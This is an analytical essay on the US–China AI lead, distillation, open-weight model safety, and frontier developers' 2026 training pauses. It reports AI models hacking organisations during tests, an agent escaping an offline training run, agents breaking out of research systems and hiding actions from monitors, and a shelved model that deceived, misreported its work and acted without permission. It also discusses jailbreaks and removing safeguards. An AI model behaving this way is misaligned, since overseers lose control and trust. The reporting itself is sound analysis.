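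Others think distillation matters less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that most distillation is fairly benign data processing, and that the campaigns Anthropic described probably had very mixed effects. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind a leader to avoid the wind. A follower can buy training data and practice environments a few months late, when they are far cheaper, and spend the savings on something else. It can also hire researchers who know the leader's methods, read what the leader publishes, or steal the model. Nobody has measured how much these methods save as carefully as they have for distillation.

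### What sixteen times the computing power is worth

The best-known estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk reported in December 2026, the institute starts from the premise that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead about in half, to about 6.5 months, which is close to Epoch's average.

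Sixteen is four doublings, so the institute's figures imply that each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months, if every doubling is worth the same amount of time. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 6.5 months depends on a few experiments, including some with DeepSeek's R1, and Ho shows that these can mislead. Distilling R1 saved several times the computing power on GPQA but more than a hundred times on MATH, a mathematics test, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Instead of a ratio of 16, the AI Futures Project has worked with a fivefold American advantage, which by the same rule would give a lead of only 7.5 months before any copying. The project expected China to be 3–6 months behind, partly because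 both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is closer to the institute's view.

If the institute is right, cutting off distillation would extend the American lead as much as quadrupling American computing power. Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12–24 months. Amodei wants that much time for alignment, though the company also benefits commercially when rivals can't copy its models.

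A longer lead allows more safety work only if whoever holds it is willing to let it shrink. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer, and she suspects that fear of China would always make the current lead seem too short.

### What followers do when the leader slows

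The formula *L* / *f* assumes that rivals continue at normal speed. But if a follower's progress depends partly on the leader's, slowing the leader slows the follower too. If the follower slows by a fraction *g*, the lead lasts *L* / (*f* − *g*) months. With a 4-month lead and a 20% slowdown, it lasts 20 months if *g* is zero and 40 months if *g* is 10%. If the follower also slows by 20%, the lead never shrinks.

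For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want researchers to ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, as they explain in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, such as smuggled chips and answers from American models used as training data. ChinaTalk tried to answer their question for two kinds of slowdown, and concluded that slowing down would shrink the lead less than many people think.

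**Limits on computing power.** In the first scenario, American companies accept limits on research inputs such as computing power. ChinaTalk expects them to lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. The rule of thumb gives a similar result for moderate cuts. If they gave up half their computing power, they would lose about 3 months of a 6.5-month lead, but if they gave up three quarters, they would lose all of it.

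Even the moderate case may be too optimistic. The rule treats the loss as a one-time event, but companies use most of their computing power for experiments. With fewer experiments, they would make fewer discoveries for as long as the limit lasted, so the loss would keep growing, as it does in the simpler arithmetic.

In the second scenario, American companies develop models as fast as before but test them for an extra six months before release. If copying is worth about six months to Chinese developers, ChinaTalk reasons, the delay would set their products back about six months too, because they would have to wait longer for new American models to learn from. The gap between American and Chinese products would stay about the same.

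This depends on Chinese developers losing nearly the whole six months. If they lost only two, the gap between released models would shrink from seven months to three. American companies' best internal models would still be two months further ahead than before, because work on them would not have slowed. So of the ways American companies could jointly gain testing time, delaying release would reduce their technical lead the least. They would lose some revenue, though, and could still be using the untested models in-house.

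The argument that followers will have less to copy is weaker for a full pause than for a delayed release. When a pause begins, a developer seven months behind can still learn from seven months' worth of better models that are already on sale. It runs out of models to copy only as it catches up, so until then the pause shortens the lead by nearly a month for every month it lasts.

Copying matters more for what happens afterwards. The Hindustan Times article compares a follower to a water-skier, who can move faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation would let them close the gap but hardly ever surpass the leader, though another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If followers rarely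 overtake, a leader that paused might stay tied for first for some time. That would reassure a government worried about losing the race, but it wouldn't help much with safety if the follower reached the same dangerous capability without doing the same alignment work.

### The restrictions of late 2026

Recent restrictions partly test how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. On 19 November, a US rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

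The Chinese developer Z.ai did not release its next flagship model that month as planned. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow from 3–6 months to about nine.

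These reports fit the view that copying is worth several months, but they are early and rely on unnamed sources. The two restrictions also arrived close together, though in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to affect different stages of development. Losing distilled data slows the later training that improves an existing model, so developers notice it soon. Losing chips slows the initial training of the next flagship. Neither restriction shows what would happen if American companies slowed down while their models stayed on sale.

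Followers may also find ways around the safeguards, as Anthropic expects. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers that give Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign servers. Some of these resellers sell the users' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improve greatly when they train on the reconstructions.

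Hiding a model's reasoning protects a lead least when the model works as an agent. A developer using Claude to write software can see each step, such as which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can record those steps, run the finished code to check it, and train on what worked. In ChinaTalk's view, this is the area where Chinese companies have copied most and are closest to the frontier. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on this kind of coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report.

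### When AI systems do the research

Coding agents can lengthen a lead because AI research is largely software work. A company speeds up as its models do more of its research, so the company with the best models speeds up first. Suppose two companies are 4 months apart, and each doubles its speed once it has a capable enough model. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first has spent 4 months at double speed and is 8 months of normal progress ahead. Ho thinks this effect could widen the gap between companies even if their relative computing power stayed the same, although in April 2026 he considered the gains at most noticeable.

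A growing lead gives a careful company more time to use for safety, and its AI systems may do safety research faster as well. But slowing down also gives up more of the lead. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the use of new models to build their successors, and that use is what makes the lead grow. If a rival abroad used its models this way and doubled its speed while the American companies worked at 80% of normal speed, the gap would close by 1.2 months every month. A 7-month lead would last less than six months, compared with 35 months if the rival stayed at normal speed.

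Chinese developers are already trying to automate their research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A follower that can automate its research has much less need to copy a leader, so slowing the leader would slow the follower much less.

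## What open-weight releases change

Some developers that catch up with the leader publish their models' weights, so everyone who runs a copy decides which precautions to take.

Many of the safety measures that a careful company pays for work only while it controls access to its model. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, can block dangerous answers because every request passes through the company's servers. Controlling access also lets a company respond to flaws found after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can patch their models, ban users or withdraw the product. A developer that has published its weights can't do any of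 this for the copies on other people's machines, or see what people do with them. People can also modify those copies to undo their safety training.

Open-weight models are also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran long hacking tests that cost about $85 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These gaps far exceed the 10% tax that worried Leike. Closed developers keep their customers mostly by offering better models, so a shrinking lead makes every added cost harder to bear.

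### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of around three months.

AISI's July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. One test had 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

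| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | Leading open models | About 7 months |

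AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and it doesn't claim to know whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The last two rows, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are a reason not to assume that the four-month average holds for every skill.

The lag also depends on when you measure it. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, counts back from the date a developer published a model's weights to the first closed model with at least the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. The lag at release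 matters more to someone preparing for a capability to spread, because it measures how soon the capability arrived in an open model.

Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in capability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in real software. The model never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

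Publishing a model doesn't mean everyone can run it on their own computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, so most users have to rent servers or go through a hosting company. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. People who can pay for servers therefore get a capability first, and hobbyists get it some months later.

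### What developers tested in late 2026

Z.ai did little to restrict GLM-5.2, which it released in June. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the model hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed. GLM-5.2 helped with developing software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed it might be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models.

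Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. This delay was a short time-to-deployment tax. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. On a test of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, while GLM-5.2 had solved 29. These figures come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which lists capability scores, including for hacking, but no safety evaluation.

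Moonshot made a different tradeoff with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, by removing hacking material from the model's training while trying to keep general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports a score of 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these scores. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor, so the precaution slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

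Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This limit rises as the frontier advances, so if a closed developer releases a much more dangerous model, Moonshot could publish an equally dangerous one afterwards and still follow its rule.

Tencent's Hy4, launched on 4 November, had similar limits. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* says the company filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing. A fuller version of the same Reuters story, by Sunil and Baptista under the same title, adds that internal specialists found no sign of higher hacking risk. Tencent also judged that the model couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. At launch, Tencent promised to publish the weights and a safety report later. Mistral released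 the weights of its Large 4 in the same period as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

The results that Moonshot and Tencent gave the press are for the models as the companies trained them. A more informative test for an open-weight release is how dangerous the model becomes after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. Doing this well takes skilled staff and computing power, so the test is part of the alignment tax.

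### Safeguards that survive publication

Since users can undo safety training, researchers have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text related to biological threats from the data by searching for suspicious terms and then using a classifier to judge the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

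The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to undo the effects of filtering (a step is one small adjustment of a model's parameters). Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that are both cheap for the developer and hard for a user to remove, though the models tested were tiny by current standards.

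The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien's team gave it to them in a prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore recover some of what its developer removed, and more capable models are probably better at combining what they find.

Hacking skill also looks harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because an excellent programmer needs to know little about pathogens but can hardly do without understanding how programs fail. GLM-5.3's unexpected gains illustrate the problem, since the skill grew out of training for related tasks. Moonshot's filtering lowered its model's score by only 9.5 points, and nobody has published figures on how much of that a determined user could restore.

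Another approach is to make a finished model resist modification. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to remove their safeguards, and reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this kind of defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail, and that it's easy to overestimate how durable a safeguard is. A developer that overestimates a safeguard can fix a hosted model after the first successful attack, but it can't fix copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

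All of this work is about misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. Removing knowledge makes sense in that case because the person needs something the model no longer has. It does much less about a model with misaligned goals. To copy itself to other computers or deceive its user, a model needs general abilities such as planning, programming and persuasion. Customers pay for those abilities, so no developer can filter them out and still have a product.

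It's also unclear which goals would persist in a modified model. Suppose a developer gives its model good intentions and publishes it, and thousands of users train copies for their own purposes, mostly harmless ones such as customer service. Some copies may keep the original intentions, others may lose them by accident, and a few users may remove them deliberately. The developer can't check which of these has happened to each copy. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that dispositions a model learns early may be more deeply ingrained than others, but it's harder to say whether they would survive a user's deliberate attempt to remove them.

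If a model has a hidden goal when its developer releases the weights, there is no particular reason to expect users' ordinary modifications to remove it. A company that discovers the problem in a model it hosts can shut the model down, but after an open release it can only warn users and hope they delete their copies.

### The case for publishing

Open weights also help people study the problem. AISI says that some safety research, including some by its own transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Huang and colleagues could measure how safety training damaged reasoning in three models because they had the weights. Outsiders studying closed models depend on whatever access the developer grants, and the developer has a stake in the results. But many of these questions don't require the strongest model, so this is a better argument for publishing models somewhat behind the frontier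 than for publishing frontier models.

Publishing weights also spreads power. A hospital or government that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data private, and no provider can change the model or take it away. Good open models make it harder for a careful leading developer to impose its will on everyone else, but for the same reason they make it harder for that developer to contain anyone dangerous.

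The most concrete argument for open-weight releases is about defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, some closed tools refused to help the company investigate because of their safety restrictions. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 operations and contained the intrusion. The account comes from an industry alliance that Nvidia helped found and that includes Hugging Face, so it is not neutral. But it describes a real drawback of strict safeguards, which can block a victim as well as an attacker.

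Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this argument is overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew changes tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Hugging Face is full of AI engineers, and most organisations that criminals attack couldn't have done what it did. Closed developers can also help defenders by giving vetted organisations less restricted versions of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their models' strongest hacking abilities.

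Developers disagree less about open models than the public dispute suggests. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open models prematurely, and OpenAI and Google joined later. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a general ban and that ordinary open models have public value. He objects to publishing the most powerful ones, which can't keep their guardrails, and wants every strong model to pass safety tests. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang says the most advanced abilities should be open to as many people as possible, but his company held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks.

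Governments have barely begun to regulate open-weight releases. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risk doesn't seem to cover open ones. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a draft Chinese rule that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but would grant it automatically for open-source technology. A US order keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, but doesn't stop anyone else from downloading them.

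### Preparing for systems that nobody controls

If people will run dangerous systems whatever careful developers do, it makes sense to reduce the damage those systems can cause. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Adaptation becomes more important as the number of developers grows, because it gets harder to control what they all build.

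"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In the case of AI-assisted ransomware, police can help avoid some attacks by making them riskier for criminals. A hospital can defend itself by fixing its software, and if that fails, good backups let it recover without paying the ransom. None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used or whether its developer cared about safety. But they shift costs from the developer, which didn't take precautions, to the hospital.

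Most of this work has to happen between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls that period an adaptation buffer. For hacking, the buffer starts when a closed model first shows a new level of skill and ends when an open model matches it. If the lags AISI measured hold, then between August and November 2026 open models would become as good at hacking as the closed models of April 2026, though AISI's caution applies to this forecast.

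During the buffer, defenders can use the closed model before attackers have anything as good. They can find flaws in their own software, repair them and install the repairs. Suppose finding the flaws takes one month, writing the repairs takes two and installing them across a country's hospitals takes six. The work takes nine months in total, so with a seven-month lag the last hospitals are exposed for two months. In this example, a better model for finding flaws would save a few weeks at most, while faster installation could eliminate the exposure.

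AI has made the last stage worse. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a repair before users receive the update, and the repair reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The wait for an update used to be fairly safe for users but has become dangerous, and software makers can respond by shortening it.

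Developers can affect how useful the buffer is. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can give defenders early access and postpone the general release. If it keeps the model secret, nobody prepares during those months. Fast progress also makes the buffer less useful. If each new generation of models required nine months of separate work and a new one arrived every six months, after two years defenders would have finished the work for fewer than three of four generations.

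Preparation of this kind suits human criminals, who are limited in number and skill and can be afraid of prison. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the researcher Steven Byrnes considers a harder case, in which most people build AI that they can control and somebody careless builds one that pursues its own goals. Christiano hopes that aligned systems could defend against it. Byrnes is pessimistic because destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and because the people in charge of aligned systems will want those systems to obey the law, respect property and wait for permission. An AI that has escaped control has no such restrictions. He also doubts that people would accept drastic enough precautions before a disaster.

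In Byrnes's scenario, ordinary precautions still give researchers some time to learn how to align stronger systems, as repaired software would in Magma's. Past some level of AI ability, though, human defenders would be too slow and would need AI systems they could trust to act for them. Those systems would have to come from developers that had paid the alignment tax.

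## What developers have done when safety was expensive

The developers closest to building such systems have a mixed record of making sacrifices for safety, and their promises have been a poor guide to what they did. OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and reportedly didn't deliver it. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model.

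### Promises

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to its Superalignment team was unusually specific. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised share of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had broken up the team less than a year after announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike wasn't neutral, since he had just lost an argument inside the company, but he had led the team and knew what it had asked for.

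The pledge was easy to make because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. The team's research was also meant to be useful years later, and it competed for chips with products that were already earning money.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

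This argument makes some sense for misuse. A criminal who can already get help from a careless company's model gains little from a second one. It is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own. If one careless system has a 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance raises the total to almost 10%. The conditions in the clause should rule that out, but OpenAI decides whether they hold. Staying more protective than the rival requires little if the rival does almost nothing. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause when it announced its pauses in 2026.

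Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Leads among American companies are so short that it may seldom have one it considers significant. The old promise would have hurt Anthropic most when a rival was close behind and the safeguards weren't ready, which is when safety advocates would most want a company to keep it.

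### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Each company then had to decide, with its rivals watching, how much to slow down.

| Action | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Its agents attack Hugging Face, and Astra shows signs of critical hacking ability | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run |
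| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | It finds that its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI stops training its frontier models and using them internally | A research model reaches the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI drops the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model falls short in internal alignment tests | Past the planned date |
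| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's August pause was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks,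 though *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also says that OpenAI always intended to release Astra.

OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. Part of that cost is ongoing, because automated monitors now read what the models do and think during training and evaluation. The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If that work takes up 30% of a company's computing power, the monitoring uses another 6% of the total, twice the share that Shlegeris imagines for his ten worried employees. In 2023, by most accounts, OpenAI refused to give a research team a fifth of its computing power. Three years later, after its agents had attacked another company, it accepted a similar percentage on part of its operations.

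OpenAI did get some safety improvement from the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with impossible or very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed both tests, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

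The safety measures also burdened customers. OpenAI warned them that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The new controls failed on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. An agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August the company had said that its staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. If this was that kind of alert, they took about five times as long.

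OpenAI responded by stopping more work than it had in August, including internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, those agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

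Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were enough. Three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified this.

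### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of willingness to pay the alignment tax, because it was based on tests before release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The model was supposed to do more complex work in ChatGPT and Codex without human help.

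The model OpenAI shelved was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent enough to finish hard tasks and keeping it from doing unauthorised things to finish them. A company selling an AI worker would like it to be persistent, so giving up some persistence for safety is an alignment tax in the ordinary sense. But businesses are also unlikely to want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI's reasons for holding the model back were probably partly commercial.

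OpenAI would have lost more if GPT-6.1 had been its only product. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company gave up an improvement but kept its existing subscribers.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse had broken into another company's systems. According to KTVU, Meta said a mistake in the set-up of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm, had given the model internet access.

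### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the least connected to an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would move the pretraining of its next model from November to January because it wanted better safeguards first. Lotz reports that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

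Anthropic is moving staff to safety work as well as delaying its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company is also building computing clusters with very restricted access, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

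If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a complete stop of six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead. Mathur cites Amodei's view that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On that estimate, the same stop would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

The real loss is probably smaller. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing inside the company and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic also gains commercially from some of the work. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them from rivals, so Anthropic would want to do it even if it cared nothing about misalignment. It is less clear that Anthropic would move engineers from the next model to alignment for commercial reasons alone.

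### Rivals and customers

Google kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, as OpenAI was restarting its training, and unveiled a more powerful model, Carbon, later that month. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as frontier-level intelligence for coding and analysis at a lower cost. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, about as long as Anthropic has postponed one training run.

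Google did take some safety measures. It planned to give a version of Neon with stronger hacking abilities only to vetted security professionals, and it says Neon keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that in Google's own tests Neon went beyond what it had been asked to do about nine times in 10,000, and that its pass rate on a test of honesty was 99.2%. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures.

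In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, the disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

It's hard to tell whether customers moved to Google, though it did offer a strong alternative. Mediasat reports that Neon ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index of AI models and first on its index of coding agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic had only paused training runs and withheld new models, and their existing models stayed on sale. Customers therefore didn't yet face the choice Leike was worried about, between a weak model from a careful company and a strong one from a careless company. Any loss of customers would come in 2027, if the postponed models arrive late and a rival has something better.

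Share prices don't settle it either. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day, then fell back to around $1.3 trillion. Its shares dropped below their original price in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Amodei announced the delay six days later, so it can't have caused the drop, but new shareholders had already lost money when he told them about "costly delays".

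### Developers that publish little

Outsiders learn of a pause only if the company discloses it, so it is difficult to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with more secretive developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to make the comparison in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and planning for existential risk. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

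Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep extremely capable systems under control.

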